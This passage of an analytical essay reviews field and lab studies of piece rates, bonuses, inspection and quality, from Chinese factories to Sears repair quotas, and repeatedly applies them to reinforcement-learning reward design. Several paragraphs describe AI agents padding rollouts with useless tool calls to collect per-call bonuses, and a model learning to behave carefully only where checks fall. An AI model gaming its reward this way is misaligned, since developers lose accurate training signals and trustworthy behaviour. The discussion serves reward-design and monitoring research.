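Shearer writes that the firm controlled the planting for quality and that "there were no differences under the two compensation systems". This could mean that the trees were equally well planted, or only that the firm inspected them in the same way. Paarsch and Shearer's evidence is indirect, since they acknowledge in the 1996 version that they have no data on quality and infer bad planting from their model and the number of trees. The accounts of Lincoln explain why its workers had reason to be careful, but do not compare these workers with similar ones on hourly pay.

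The home-services study is the most informative about the limits of charging for faults. Technicians on piece rates finished jobs faster than those on hourly wages and had similar defect rates, but their customers were less satisfied. The company could presumably recognize a defective repair more easily than a hurried explanation or a brusque manner. The study did not assign technicians to pay systems at random, so those on piece rates may have differed from the start, but the pattern is what the multitask model predicts when a firm can observe only part of quality.

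Safelite had unusually good conditions for charging workers for their mistakes. Faults showed up quickly, one person was responsible for each, and the company already had the necessary records from a computer system installed to manage stock and reduce delays. Lazear notes that the case for piece rates is especially strong in such a firm and that others may do better with hourly pay. Some firms have given up piece rates. The firms in these studies mostly chose piece rates because their work suited them, so their results probably overstate how well quality would survive under piece rates elsewhere.

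An agent's tool calls meet only some of these conditions. A developer with an answer key can see when the final answer is wrong, but not which of forty calls caused the error. Withholding the bonus when the answer is wrong is like charging the worker for a broken windshield, but useless calls still earn the full bonus when they come before a right answer. To penalize those calls, the developer would have to find out what the model would have answered without them, for instance by rerunning the question with some calls removed, and pay for the computing each time.

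## Factory and data-entry experiments: what happened to the quality nobody paid for

To measure how a quantity bonus affects quality, researchers have to see faults that the employer cannot. If the employer saw them too, workers would have a reason to be careful under any pay scheme. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) hired inspectors at five factories in Fujian, in south-eastern China. The inspectors secretly checked everything that 126 workers made, with and without a quantity bonus.

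### Secret inspectors in Chinese factories

The factories made clocks, alarms and GPS devices. Workers in the experiment worked alone on simple jobs, such as packing wall clocks or pressing components into clock modules. Their employers counted each worker's output but checked the quality of at most 5 per cent of it, and did not record who had made a faulty unit, so workers risked little by being careless. The hired inspectors worked in a separate room or after the workers had gone home, and counted each worker's defects per hour. They divided the count by the number of mistakes the worker could have made, since some jobs, such as packing an alarm, have several steps that can go wrong.

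Each session lasted about three days. After a first round under normal conditions, management gave a random half of the workers a letter offering a bonus and the other half a letter that only thanked them for their hard work. The two halves swapped in the next round. In one session, where workers had averaged 597 units an hour, the bonus was 0.2 yuan for each unit beyond 700. In another, workers earned an average bonus of 25 yuan for the day on top of a wage of 60 to 65 yuan.

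The nine sessions produced 2,272 hourly records. Compared with the letter of thanks, the bonus raised output by 16.2 per cent and the defect rate by 72.4 per cent. An earlier version under the same title, by Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2013), gives 25.6 and 61.3 per cent for the same workers because it compares the bonus hours with the first round. The letter of thanks alone raised output by 9.4 per cent, so the comparison with the letter better measures the effect of the money.

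Quality did fall with the bonus, but probably by less than the 72 per cent figure for defects suggests. That figure comes from a regression on the logarithm of the defect rate, and a quarter of the hours had no defects. Zero has no logarithm, so Hong and colleagues added one ten-millionth to every rate. On that scale, a rise from zero to 1 per cent counts as 11.5, while a rise from 1 to 2 per cent counts as 0.7. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how often workers made any mistake at all. The plain averages show a smaller change, from 1.2 per cent of possible mistakes with the letter of thanks to 1.6 per cent with the bonus, and the difference is just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

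The firms may still have gained, because output net of defects rose in every version of the analysis. A rough example is a flat-wage worker who makes 100 units an hour, each with one possible defect. The changes measured among flat-wage workers would raise that worker's output to 129 units and the defect rate from 2.4 to 3.2 per cent, adding about 27 sound units and fewer than two faulty ones. Before counting the cost of the bonus, the firm would lose money only if each faulty unit cost it more than about 16 sound units bring in.

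### Why workers on a flat wage responded more

Three of the factories normally paid by the hour and two by the piece. Nearly all of the change came from the factories that paid by the hour.

| | Flat base wage (64 workers) | Piece-rate base pay (62 workers) |
|---|---|---|
| Output, bonus compared with letter of thanks | +29.0% | +3.7% |
| Defects, same comparison on the log scale | +97.0% | No significant change |
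| Average defect rate, letter of thanks | 2.37% | 0.123% |
| Average defect rate, bonus | 3.16% | 0.125% |
| Bonus hours in which workers reached the target | 87% | 31% |

Hong and colleagues attribute this to how hard the workers were already trying. Their model is a version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's, in which effort on quantity makes effort on quality harder. They add the assumption that each further increase in speed is harder than the last. Suppose a worker whose pace is x above comfortable will speed up only if each extra unit pays more than x². A bonus of 1 per unit moves a worker with no piece rate from x = 0 to x = 1. A worker who already earns 3 per unit is working at x = √3, or about 1.73, and the same bonus takes them only to x = 2. Their speed rises by about a quarter as much, so their effort on quality falls less.

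The effect of the letter of thanks supports this account. The letter raised output by about 21 per cent among flat-wage workers, who evidently had effort to spare, and by an insignificant 1 per cent among the others. On the log scale, the flat-wage workers' defects did not change, which suggests that they could work faster without getting careless, and did so when they weren't rewarded for cutting corners. But their plain average defect rate rose from 1.9 to 2.4 per cent, so the letter may have done some harm to quality.

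The target offers another explanation. The bonus applied only to units beyond the target, which workers on piece rates missed in more than two thirds of the hours when a bonus was available. Anyone who didn't expect to reach it had no new reason to hurry. A bonus on every unit might have made these workers speed up more and lowered the quality of their work further.

The researchers did not assign base pay at random, so only the comparison between bonus and no bonus is a proper experiment, not the one between the piece-rate factories and the others. The piece-rate factories did different jobs, mostly fitting clock components, and their defect rate before the experiment was only 0.13 per cent, compared with 1.9 per cent in the others. Those jobs may have offered fewer chances to make mistakes.

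An existing piece rate would not protect an agent in this way, because a model does not tire. Even if a model already makes many calls, a bonus can lead it to add useless ones.

Two other studies suggest that secrecy was essential to the result in Fujian. Hong and colleagues note that Hossain and List had earlier offered a quantity bonus in one of the same factories, for tasks where management could observe quality, and found no loss of quality. They also cite an experiment in which an economics journal paid referees to submit their reports on time. The referees became much faster. Their recommendations to the editor, who knew their identities, were as good as before, but their anonymous reports to authors became slightly shorter.

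### Checking one worker in two, or one in ten

Heywood and colleagues tested how the frequency of checking affects quality, using student interns in Shenzhen hired through a real data-processing company. They drew 60 interns by lot from more than 200 applicants, and 59 finished. The interns typed in survey questionnaires that another firm had already entered and checked, so a computer could find almost every error, including those the managers never saw.

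For the first seven working days, the interns earned 50 yuan a shift regardless of output. For the remaining ten, they earned 1.2 yuan per questionnaire. In both periods, managers checked a random half of the morning shift each day but only a tenth of the afternoon shift. A second draw had assigned the interns to shifts, and they did not know that the checking rates differed. Interns whose work contained errors got a reprimand and, in the second period, also a fine. As a share of the day's pay, the fine was 1.5 times the error rate. An intern who entered 50 questionnaires with a 4 per cent error rate would lose 6 per cent of 60 yuan, or 3.60 yuan, if a manager checked that day.

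| Daily chance of a check | Errors, fixed pay | Errors, piece rate | Words a day, fixed pay | Words a day, piece rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.54% | 3.69% | 14,200 | 15,900 |
| 50% | 3.54% | 3.37% | 11,300 | 12,200 |

Output rose by 12 per cent in the lightly checked group and 8 per cent in the other. The error rate rose slightly in the first group and fell slightly in the second. Neither change is very certain by itself, but the difference between them, 0.32 percentage points, is statistically significant. For someone entering 15,900 words a day, that is about 50 errors a day.

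Under fixed pay, by contrast, the two groups made exactly the same share of errors, although managers checked one group five times as often. Checks made no visible difference to quality when they led only to a reprimand, but they did once pay depended on them. The same applies to reward design, where an algorithm learns nothing from a developer who reads thousands of rollouts but never changes the score as a result.

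The fines were small, which may be why their effect was small. Reducing errors by one percentage point saved an intern 1.5 per cent of their pay on a day with a check. The average saving was 0.75 per cent of pay in the morning group and 0.15 per cent in the afternoon group. An intern who had to slow down by more than their group's percentage to remove a point of errors would have lost money.

The interns also seem to have responded to how often they themselves were checked. In a separate analysis, Heywood and colleagues replaced the group's checking rate with the share of days so far on which a manager had checked each intern. Under piece rates, interns who had been checked more often made fewer errors. The group's rate explained the results somewhat better, perhaps because interns also noticed how often managers checked their colleagues. A model trained by reinforcement learning has no colleagues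 to watch, but a penalty on one rollout still affects its behaviour in general because all the rollouts in a batch contribute to the same adjustment.

No group stayed on fixed pay for the whole month, so some of the gain in output may come from practice. Every closely checked intern also worked in the morning. That group was already entering 2,900 fewer words a day before the piece rate began. Heywood and colleagues take this as a sign that strict checking discourages people on a fixed wage, but it could equally be a difference between mornings and afternoons. The result for errors is safer because it depends on how each group changed, so any constant effect of the time of day would cancel out.

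Heywood and colleagues cite other experiments with similar results. In rural Malawi, checking led workers to improve the quality of their work but produce somewhat less. At an American call centre that raised donations, employees cheated less when the employer monitored them more closely.

### Interns who cared about the job

Some interns did good work with little checking. Heywood and colleagues asked the interns whether they found the job meaningful, whether internships were hard to get, and how much they had expected to earn. Each additional point on a 0-to-4 scale of meaningfulness was associated with an error rate 0.18 points lower and almost 700 more words typed a day. Interns who thought internships were hard to find also made fewer errors and tended to type more. Those who had expected higher pay typed more but made more errors.

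Heywood and colleagues then used these estimates to compare two hypothetical interns. The committed intern found the job meaningful, thought it hard to replace and had modest expectations of pay. The uncommitted intern was the opposite. Committed interns made far fewer errors where managers seldom checked, but most of this advantage disappeared with frequent checks. The estimated performance of a committed intern on fixed pay with few checks was almost the same as that of an uncommitted intern on a piece rate with many. A firm can therefore spend its money on careful hiring or on inspection, and gains least from doing both. These are correlations, since researchers can't randomly assign commitment, and capable people may find the work more meaningful.

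Developers have a limited version of the same choice. They can start with a model already trained to read its search results carefully and hope to need fewer checks. But reinforcement learning can erase such habits, as it did in *ToolVision*.

### When a piece rate went with better work

In *Carrots that Look Like Sticks*, Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2012) found that workers on a piece rate did more careful work than workers on a flat wage, even though nobody had told them of any fine for mistakes. The multitask model does not predict this result.

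The researchers hired 66 people through a temporary employment agency to prepare fundraising letters for a charity in Chicago. The job lasted two days, and only those whose work was satisfactory on the first day could return for the second. One group earned $9 an hour. The other earned $8 an hour plus 20 cents per envelope, which came to about $10.60 an hour. The workers had to put each letter into the right envelope with the right enclosures. They also had to look up each address in a long list and record it. This task was easy but slow, and the employer did not seem to be watching it closely.

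The piece-rate workers skipped or botched this dull recording task much less often than the others, with 0.20 errors per envelope compared with 0.49. They also made fewer critical errors, such as sending a letter to the wrong household, with 0.003 per envelope compared with 0.034. But they were no faster, packing about 13 envelopes an hour compared with the others' 14, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

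The tenfold difference in critical errors looks fragile. The flat-wage figures vary so widely that one worker who spoiled nearly every envelope could account for almost the whole gap. A rank-based test, which gives less weight to extreme cases, still shows a difference, but the recording errors are the stronger evidence.

Al-Ubaydli and colleagues explain the result by what the workers could infer from how they were paid. The workers did not know how well this employer could check their work. Paying by the piece requires counting the pieces, and an employer who can easily count them can probably inspect them too. A piece rate is thus a sign of good monitoring, and workers who interpret it that way have a reason to be careful as well as quick.

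To test this, the researchers ran a laboratory game with students in San Diego. In each round, a manager chose fixed pay or a piece rate, and a worker then chose low or high quantity and low or high quality, scored as 1 or 2. A quarter of the managers could detect low quality, and the worker was fined 30 points when they did. The rest could not detect it and had to pay 40 points to use a piece rate. Workers never learned which kind of manager they had. In half of the sessions, a computer chose the pay scheme at random, so workers could infer nothing about the manager from it.

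| Who chose the pay | Pay scheme | Average quantity | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | Fixed | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Computer | Piece rate | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Manager | Fixed | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Manager | Piece rate | 1.9 | 1.8 |

The payoffs explain the difference. A worker on a piece rate who chose high quantity earned 20 points with high quality. With low quality, they earned 40 if the manager could not check quality and 10 if the manager could. Low quality therefore earned more on average unless the chance of facing a manager who could check was above two thirds. When the computer chose the pay, that chance was always one quarter. When managers chose, 72 per cent of those who could check picked the piece rate, compared with 1 per cent of those who could not. A worker offered a piece rate therefore had about a 96 per cent chance of facing a manager who could check. High quality now earned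 more on average, and in these sessions the piece rate raised both quantity and quality.

To test whether the piece-rate workers in Chicago were simply grateful for the higher pay, the researchers surprised another group of temporary workers with $18 an hour instead of $9. Output and most kinds of error barely changed. Recording errors fell from 0.52 to 0.33 per envelope, but with 55 workers this could be due to chance. Gratitude for an extra $1.60 an hour is therefore an unlikely explanation. The field experiment did not measure what the workers in Chicago believed, so it can't show whether they reasoned about monitoring. The laboratory game shows that people can reason this way when the rules set out the fines and the odds.

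### Could a model take a bonus as a sign of checking?

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model does not see the developer choose between reward schemes, so it cannot infer anything from that choice. If no rollout loses points for leaving search results unread, a bonus for searching gives the model no incentive to read them.

The signal could have some effect if the prompt described the scoring. Language models learn from human writing, in which people who know that someone is counting their work often expect an inspection too. A model might therefore begin training with careful rollouts, but it would stay careful only where care improved its answers or carelessness was actually penalized.

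Something similar may happen to people over a longer period, which would reconcile the results from Chicago and Fujian. The temporary workers had two days with an unfamiliar employer. The factory workers knew their employer and had reason to believe that almost nobody checked their work and that nobody could trace a fault to them. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues remark that workers would need a long time with an employer to be sure its monitoring was weak. A model may make thousands of attempts in a single training run, so it is much more like the experienced factory workers than the temporary ones.

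### Paying for right answers as well as attempts

An employer who can check everything can also pay for quality directly. Rubin, Samek and Sheremeta (2016), in *Loss Aversion and the Quantity-Quality Tradeoff*, studied a scheme much like a per-action bonus combined with an outcome reward. They gave 287 students in Wisconsin five minutes to add up sets of five two-digit numbers. Every student earned 10 cents per attempt, right or wrong. Depending on the group, a correct answer earned either nothing extra or an additional 5 cents to $3. Students had to wait five seconds before submitting each answer, so someone who typed answers without doing the sums could get through up to 60 problems.

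| Extra pay per correct answer | Average attempts |
|---|---|
| $0.00 | 31.4 |
| $0.05 | 23.7 |
| $0.25 | 17.0 |
| $0.50 | 17.7 |
| $1.00 | 13.4 |
| $3.00 | 13.6 |

When only attempts earned money, students submitted 38 per cent of their answers within six seconds, too fast for most of them to have done the sum. When they also earned $1 or more per correct answer, that share fell to 1 per cent. The error rate kept falling as the extra pay for correct answers rose. The number of correct answers rose until the extra pay reached 25 to 50 cents, then levelled off, because students made fewer attempts but got a larger share of them right.

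A student's best strategy depends on how long a problem takes to solve. Someone who needs 30 seconds per problem can solve 10 or skip through 60 in the same time. Skipping earns $6.00. With an extra 25 cents per correct answer, solving earns only 10 × $0.35 = $3.50, and the extra must reach 50 cents for solving to earn as much as skipping. This is the same condition as for the padded rollouts described earlier, (T − 1) × b > R. Here T is 6, because one solution takes as long as six skips, and b is 10 cents, so padding earns more whenever R is below 50 cents.

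The students were much more careful than their pay justified. Rubin and colleagues calculated that at 25 cents only 15 per cent of them were fast enough to gain from solving the problems, yet the group averaged 17 attempts instead of the 60 that would have earned most people more. Even with no pay for accuracy, the average was about half the maximum. Some people evidently like to get sums right, or feel that they should. A model may lose any such habit in training, so a modest reward for quality would probably protect quality less well in models than in people.

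Students who particularly disliked losses were more likely to take the certain 10 cents when the pay for accuracy was low or zero, and this difference shrank as that pay rose.

### How much checking is enough

The Fujian factories sampled up to 5 per cent of units and traced none of them, and quality still fell among flat-wage workers. In Shenzhen, errors rose a little despite a 10 per cent chance of a small fine. A 50 per cent chance prevented this rise, although more than 3 per cent of entries were still wrong. In Wisconsin, the computer checked every answer, but students still typed rubbish when a right answer earned them too little.

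The effect of checking therefore depends on the size of the penalty. A worker who cares only about average pay responds to the rate of checking multiplied by the penalty. In Shenzhen, a fine five times as large would have given the lightly checked interns the same average incentive as the others, with a fifth as many inspections. Heywood and colleagues did not try this. Employers can rarely raise fines very far anyway, because people resent and fear large random fines and, as Al-Ubaydli and colleagues point out, laws and unions limit them.

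Developers have more freedom. Suppose each search earns a bonus of b, and the developer checks a random share m of rollouts and deducts a penalty of f for every useless search found there. If the checks catch every useless search in those rollouts, the average reward for a useless search is b − m × f. With b = 0.05, making this average negative requires a penalty above 0.1 if the developer checks half of the rollouts, above 0.5 for a tenth and above 1.0 for a twentieth. If the checks catch only half of the useless searches, these figures double.

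Rare checks make the training score noisier. At the break-even penalties, the average penalty for one useless search is 0.05 whether the developer checks half of the rollouts or a tenth. But the standard deviation is 0.05 when half are checked and 0.15 when a tenth are, so the algorithm needs more rollouts to detect that useless searches lower the score. The developer also has to choose the rollouts at random, so that the model cannot predict which ones will be checked. If the developer checked only medical questions, for example, the model could learn to search carefully on those and keep padding the rest.

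## A shoe manufacturer that gave up piece rates

A firm can drop its piece rate instead of paying for enough inspection to make it safe. Most American shoe manufacturers did so between the 1970s and the 1990s, while struggling to survive competition from imports. Freeman and Kleiner studied the change across the industry, and in detail at one large company, in *The Last American Shoe Manufacturers* (1998; final version 2005). Productivity at that company fell after it switched to time rates, but profit rose.

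### Why the company switched

Before the Civil War, shoemaking employed more people than any other American industry. By the mid-1990s it ranked 80th out of 94, according to Monthly Labor Review's *Productivity down, costs down?* (2005), a summary of the published study. Freeman and Kleiner used records of individual factories over time and found that those where labour made up a large share of costs were the most likely to close.

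The company had traditionally paid most of its shop-floor workers by the piece. Workers on piece rates can raise their count by skimping on quality or using more material than they need, so the company had to pay for a large inspection system. Piece rates also made it expensive to change styles. The company wanted to move to continuous flow production, in which each shoe goes straight from one worker to the next instead of waiting in a pile. Workers would rotate between jobs and switch tasks quickly when a new style arrived, but on a piece rate, a worker who is fast at one job loses money every time they move to an unfamiliar one.

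### How profit can rise when productivity falls

After the switch, the company spent less on wages, inspection, wasted material, stocks of unfinished shoes and insurance against workplace injuries. It could also introduce new styles more easily. These savings were worth more than the lost output.

A hypothetical factory that makes 900 pairs a day shows how this can happen. On piece rates, each worker makes 20 pairs a day and earns $120. On time rates, each makes 18 pairs and earns $105, so the factory needs 50 workers instead of 45.

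| Daily cost | Piece rates | Time rates |
|---|---|---|
| Shop-floor pay | $5,400 | $5,250 |
| Inspectors, at $120 each | $720 (six) | $360 (three) |
| Wasted material | $700 | $400 |
| Injury insurance | $540 | $260 |
| Holding unfinished shoes | $250 | $100 |
| Total | $7,610 | $6,370 |

Output per shop-floor worker falls by 10 per cent, but the factory makes $1,240 more profit a day if the shoes sell for the same price. Monthly Labor Review points out that productivity figures of this kind leave out the inspectors, which accounts for part of the fall. If the factory counted them, its output per person would fall by less than 4 per cent, from 17.6 pairs to 17.0.

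In this example, $750 of the gain comes from paying each worker $15 less. That money moves from the workers to the owners, so only the other $490 is a saving in real resources. An AI developer who drops a per-action bonus saves nothing on wages, because a training reward is only a number in a calculation. Any savings would come from fewer wasted calls and less checking to catch them.

There is less evidence on quality than on cost. Heywood and colleagues cite the study as a case in which quality rose as productivity fell. Lower spending on inspection would not by itself prove that quality rose, since a company can also save money by checking less. But this company had less reason to check, because its workers no longer earned more by rushing.

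### Gain-sharing at a car-parts maker

A time rate removes the reward for rushing but also the direct reward for working hard. Gain-sharing is meant to restore some of that reward without counting each person's output. The firm measures a group's improvement in cost or quality and pays part of the value to everyone in the group.

Helper and Kleiner (2009), in *International Differences in Lean Production, Productivity, and Employee Attitudes*, followed five plants of one company that switched from piece rates or time rates to gain-sharing. The company, which they call SP, made electrical car parts such as ignition switches. Helper and Kleiner visited the plants over eight years, surveyed more than 1,800 employees and obtained confidential monthly accounts.

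Piece rates had worked well at SP's older plant in Massachusetts while its products seldom changed. One long-serving manager said that workers kept finding quicker ways to do their jobs, which raised productivity by 2 to 3 per cent a year for decades. But workers wanted a large stock of parts between stations, so that a slower colleague could not hold them up. This stock slowed orders, and a worker could make many bad parts before an inspector found the first.

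The system broke down when SP began to introduce about fifty new products a year. Each one needed a new rate, which workers feared would be too low and managers feared would be too high. Workers also feared losing pay while they learned the job. A manager recalled that workers did not want to work on new products, and that the only way to introduce them was to offer generous rates.

SP also replaced individual machines with work cells, in which six to eight people around a circular line passed each part directly to the next station. A cell can work only as fast as its slowest member. If five people can each handle 60 parts an hour and the sixth can handle 45, the cell makes 45. A piece rate that led one of the five to handle 80 would not increase the cell's output.

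Wages for direct production work were only about 8 per cent of SP's total costs. If output per worker fell by 10 per cent at the same wage, labour cost per part would rise by 11 per cent, but total cost by only about 0.9 per cent. Modest savings on stock or faulty parts could offset that.

Under gain-sharing, everyone in a plant except a few top managers received the same percentage of their pay as a bonus. At first, the percentage depended on productivity, defects and customer satisfaction. SP later factored in the costs of materials and capital, and the controller of the Massachusetts plant said "only three people in the company understand how it is calculated". The bonus ranged from nothing to 15 per cent of pay, whereas piece rates had added 50 to 100 per cent to the base wage.

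SP set the new hourly wage at 132 per cent of the old piece-rate base and protected existing pay for two years, but the fastest workers eventually lost four to five dollars an hour. Among the former piece-rate workers who answered the survey, 45 per cent reported a pay cut and 27 per cent a rise. Managers said only about a tenth of the operators left because of the change. Many of the workers were immigrants with few other job options, so a firm whose best workers could easily find jobs elsewhere might have lost more of those workers.

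### What the gain-sharing figures compare

Helper and Kleiner estimate that gain-sharing raised sales per employee by 18 per cent and gross profit per employee, after the cost of running the plan, by 17 per cent. Value added per employee, which is sales minus the cost of materials, rose by 10 per cent.

The paper describes the changes as a quasi-experiment in which the later plants to adopt gain-sharing serve as a control group for the earlier ones. The dates of the accounts weaken that comparison.

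| Plants | Pay before gain-sharing | Gain-sharing began | Accounts used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts (two) | Piece rates at one, hourly pay at the other | January 1996, after a gradual start | December 1989 to April 2000 |
| Florida | Hourly pay | January 2001 | January 1999 to March 2002 |
| Ohio | Hourly pay | January 2002 | January 1999 to March 2002 |
| United Kingdom | Piece rates, then hourly pay with a group bonus | Planned for March 2003 | March 1999 to December 2003 |

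The data include no figures from other plants to compare with the Massachusetts plants when they switched to gain-sharing in 1996. Most of the months with gain-sharing in the American data come from Massachusetts, so the estimates depend largely on comparing those plants before and after the switch. During the same decade, SP was automating the plants' assembly lines and designing more profitable products. The estimates control for each plant's assets, share of non-production staff and previous month's results, but these controls are unlikely to account fully for those other changes.

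The estimates also combine two different changes, because the two Massachusetts plants started from different pay systems. Moving from hourly pay to gain-sharing adds an incentive, while moving from piece rates replaces a strong individual incentive with a weak collective one. The plants' accounts can't be separated because staff moved back and forth between them, so the estimates can't show how much the older plant gained from giving up piece rates.

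That plant did save money on compensation for injured workers, which averaged $413,000 a year from 1989 to 1995 and $203,000 from 1996 to 1999. The difference equalled about a tenth of the plant's direct labour payroll. These figures are not adjusted for inflation or hours worked, and automation may have made the work safer, but the shoe company also saved on workers' compensation insurance after its own switch.

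### Do people free-ride on a group bonus?

The standard objection to group pay is that each person makes all of their own effort but receives only a small share of the benefit. Suppose a faulty part costs a plant $500, and half of that comes out of a bonus shared equally by 250 people, so each of them loses $1. Someone who earns $10.60 an hour and could prevent the fault with ten minutes of unpaid work would give up time worth $1.77 to save $1, even though the group would save $250. A worker who cares only about their own pay leaves the job to somebody else, which economists call free-riding.

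The dollar is close to Helper and Kleiner's estimate of what each worker at SP lost from a defective part. Yet workers sometimes did far more than that loss would justify. In 1995, many volunteered to sort through 80,000 parts in their own time to find the 5 per cent that were faulty. They had ninety minutes before the customer's truck arrived, and missing it would have meant sending the parts by air at a dollar each.

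Recognition and information may have contributed as much to the improvements as the bonus did. Workers who caught a defect just before it left the plant got their names on a plaque in the lunchroom, and seemed pleased by this. Managers held regular meetings to explain the bonus and what affected it. Helper and Kleiner found the largest improvements in Massachusetts, where workers were also the most likely to say that they understood their responsibilities and heard about customers' complaints.

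Other evidence fits the objection better. The surprising efforts were most common in the plan's early months. The chief executive said in 1999 that gain-sharing seemed to have improved on-time delivery but not quality. Quality problems left the newer Massachusetts plant without a bonus for a whole year and kept bonuses low at the other plants that had paid by the hour. Helper and Kleiner could not tell whether these problems were outside the workers' control or arose because low-paid workers were saving effort. Everyone can also see a late delivery more easily than one careless weld, so colleagues can put pressure on whoever caused the delay.

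An outcome reward resembles a group bonus in that every call in a successful rollout shares the credit, though a single model has no colleagues to leave the work to. A useless call gains credit when the rollout succeeds and loses it when the rollout fails, so if the call is equally common in both cases, the outcome reward on average neither encourages nor discourages it.

### When dropping the piece rate paid off

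Frequent product changes were part of the case against piece rates at both companies. Setting a rate is worthwhile if the job stays the same for years, as fitting windshields did at Safelite. Lincoln Electric kept its piece rates, but fifty new products a year would have caused constant disputes over retiming jobs.

Both companies also reorganized production so that work passed quickly from one person to the next. A fast worker then helps only if the next person can keep up, but individual piece rates reward the extra speed either way. A fault made at one station also soon causes problems for workers at another.

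The savings came from costs that the piece count left out, such as scrap, stock, injuries and inspection. A piece rate may still be better where those costs are small or where the firm can charge them to the worker responsible. Helper and Kleiner conclude that the most profitable form of pay depends on the product and the firm's other policies. A developer can prevent some needless calls by removing a bonus once it has served its purpose, as Moonshot AI did while training Kimi K2.5.

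Both companies changed their production systems along with their pay, and SP also redesigned its products. Freeman and Kleiner argue that firms usually change such policies together, so trying to isolate one of them misdescribes what happened. Suppose that time rates alone would have cost a factory $300 a day in lost output, and that continuous flow with the old piece rates would have cost it $200 a day because workers resisted moving between jobs. If both changes together gained $1,000 a day, switching to time rates would lose $300 under the old production system but gain $1,200 under the new one. A company that makes both changes at once observes only the $1,000 gain. A developer can train copies of the same model with, for example, a bonus, a limit on calls, both, or neither, and measure how the effect of one depends on the other.

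## Sears repair shops and Wells Fargo branches: targets that produced unneeded services

Mechanics and bank clerks, unlike Safelite's windshield installers, can create demand for what they sell. A mechanic tells the customer which parts need replacing and then replaces them. A bank clerk can talk a customer into a second account, or open one without asking. If their employer rewards the number of repairs or accounts, they can raise that number whether or not customers need more, just as an AI agent can run more searches than a task needs.

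### Commissions and quotas at Sears

Around 1990, the American retailer Sears, Roebuck began paying commissions at its car repair shops and cut the hourly wages of mechanics and of the service advisers who dealt with customers. The Los Angeles Times' *Sears Offered Prizes, Trips* (June 1992) describes the scheme from the accounts of employees and California's Department of Consumer Affairs. A union official put the commission at 3 per cent of sales up to $110,000 and 6 per cent of anything above that. Sears also set quotas for particular jobs, including wheel alignments, shock absorbers and brakes. Shops competed to sell the most springs and brake calipers. The winners got baseball tickets, and managers of the top-selling departments got a trip to the Indianapolis 500.

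Chester Swart, who had worked at one Sears shop for 14 years, told the newspaper that he was instructed to sell $147 of parts and service an hour. Managers tracked each employee's sales weekly and could dismiss those who fell too far below the shop's average. *Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009) describes $147 an hour as the quota for Sears's repair staff in general, but the newspaper reported it only as Swart's account of his own instructions.

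If Swart's figure is right, the quota probably put more pressure on staff than the commission did. A 3 per cent commission on a needless $223 repair paid the employee $6.69, little reward for the risk of being caught. But the same repair covered 91 minutes of a $147-an-hour target, and employees who missed the target could lose their jobs.

Sears denied encouraging overselling and said the quotas were sales goals based on cautious forecasts of each shop's workload. It also pointed out that commissions were normal in the trade, and pay consultants agreed. One of them, Harry Weisbrod, said mechanics on commission tend to work faster, but that employers invite abuse when they add a quota and a prize for whoever does the most brake jobs.

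### Undercover cars

Customers often can't tell whether their car needed a new part, even after the mechanic has fitted it. Economists call such services credence goods, because the buyer has to take the seller's word for them. California's Bureau of Automotive Repair got around this by sending undercover investigators to Sears with cars whose condition it already knew. Staff sold the investigators unnecessary parts or service on 90 per cent of 38 initial visits, at an average cost of $223. In June 1992, the bureau's parent agency, the Department of Consumer Affairs, announced that it would seek to revoke or suspend the registrations of all 72 Sears repair shops in the state.

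Ordinary customers probably fared better than the investigators. The bureau was following up complaints, not sampling shops at random, and Time's *Systematic Looting* reports that the bureau accused nearly half of the 72 shops, not all of them, of routine overcharging. The 90 per cent figure also can't show how much of the overselling came from the pay scheme, because there is no comparison with shops that paid by the hour.

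The rise in complaints is weaker evidence against the new scheme than it seems. Complaints about Sears repair shops rose by 50 per cent in three years, roughly the period of the scheme, but fraud complaints about all repair shops in California rose by 66 per cent in four years, from 6,190 to about 10,300. The bureau attributed the statewide rise to greater public awareness of its work and to a recession that kept old cars on the road.

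The employees' accounts link the quotas to the overselling more directly. In the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Sears Auto Mechanic Sues* (1992), mechanic Jerry Waddy alleges that Sears fired him for refusing to meet quotas by cutting corners on oil changes and radiator servicing. He also said that Sears pressed mechanics to find extra work. If his account is accurate, the same quotas led to both worse repairs and unneeded ones.

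### What Sears and its competitors changed

Sears ended commissions and quotas for its repair staff within weeks of the charges. Its chairman, Edward Brennan, admitted that the company's goal-setting had "created an environment where mistakes did occur". By then, repair sales had fallen 15 per cent nationally and 20 per cent in California. Sears put the lost revenue at about $700,000 a day.

It settled in September 1992 without admitting wrongdoing. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sears to Repair Image With $46 Million in Coupons* (1992), the terms included:

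- $50 in store coupons for anyone in the country who had bought one of five kinds of part to which, the state said, Sears had attached strict quotas
- full refunds for Californians who believed that Sears had charged them more than $50 for unneeded repairs
- $3.5 million for the cost of the investigation and $1.5 million for training mechanics at community colleges
- three years' probation for the California shops, with further undercover visits.

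The coupons' publicized value of $46.6 million assumes that all 933,000 eligible purchases led to a claim. Sears expected the settlement to cost $15 million after tax, not counting refunds. It lost $15 million in sales every three weeks, though lost sales are not the same as lost profit.

Before Sears dropped the quotas, it tried a more targeted remedy. After learning of the investigation, it told staff to measure the height of a car's bumper from the ground before selling the owner new springs, so that the sale depended on evidence that the customer needed them. A developer could similarly give a bonus for a search only on questions that the model cannot answer without searching, as Mao and colleagues did for image tools.

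The Los Angeles Times' *Companies Rethink Sales Incentives in Wake of Sears Case* (1992) describes other firms that changed their pay schemes. Pep Boys, a chain of car-parts and repair shops, had just put its mechanics on commission but paid them nothing for redoing a repair. The company reported far fewer complaints about botched work. The rule resembles Safelite's charge for broken windshields, and neither penalizes unneeded work that is done well. A mechanic who correctly replaces a good set of brakes never has to redo the job. Kmart tested $100 bonuses for the salespeople with the best results in customer surveys. Surveys can detect rudeness and delay, but a customer who does not know that a repair was needless may give it the top rating.

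Sears faced another California case even after it had ended the commissions. In 2015, it agreed to pay $450,000 to settle the case, which began when the Bureau of Automotive Repair inspected its shops. ABC30's *Sears Automotive Repair center to pay $450K in civil penalties* reports that the inspectors found Sears had oversold engine oil and repairs. Sears again admitted no wrongdoing. The report does not describe how Sears paid its mechanics by then, so the case could reflect new incentives or the advantage that any mechanic has over a customer.

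### Eight products per household at Wells Fargo

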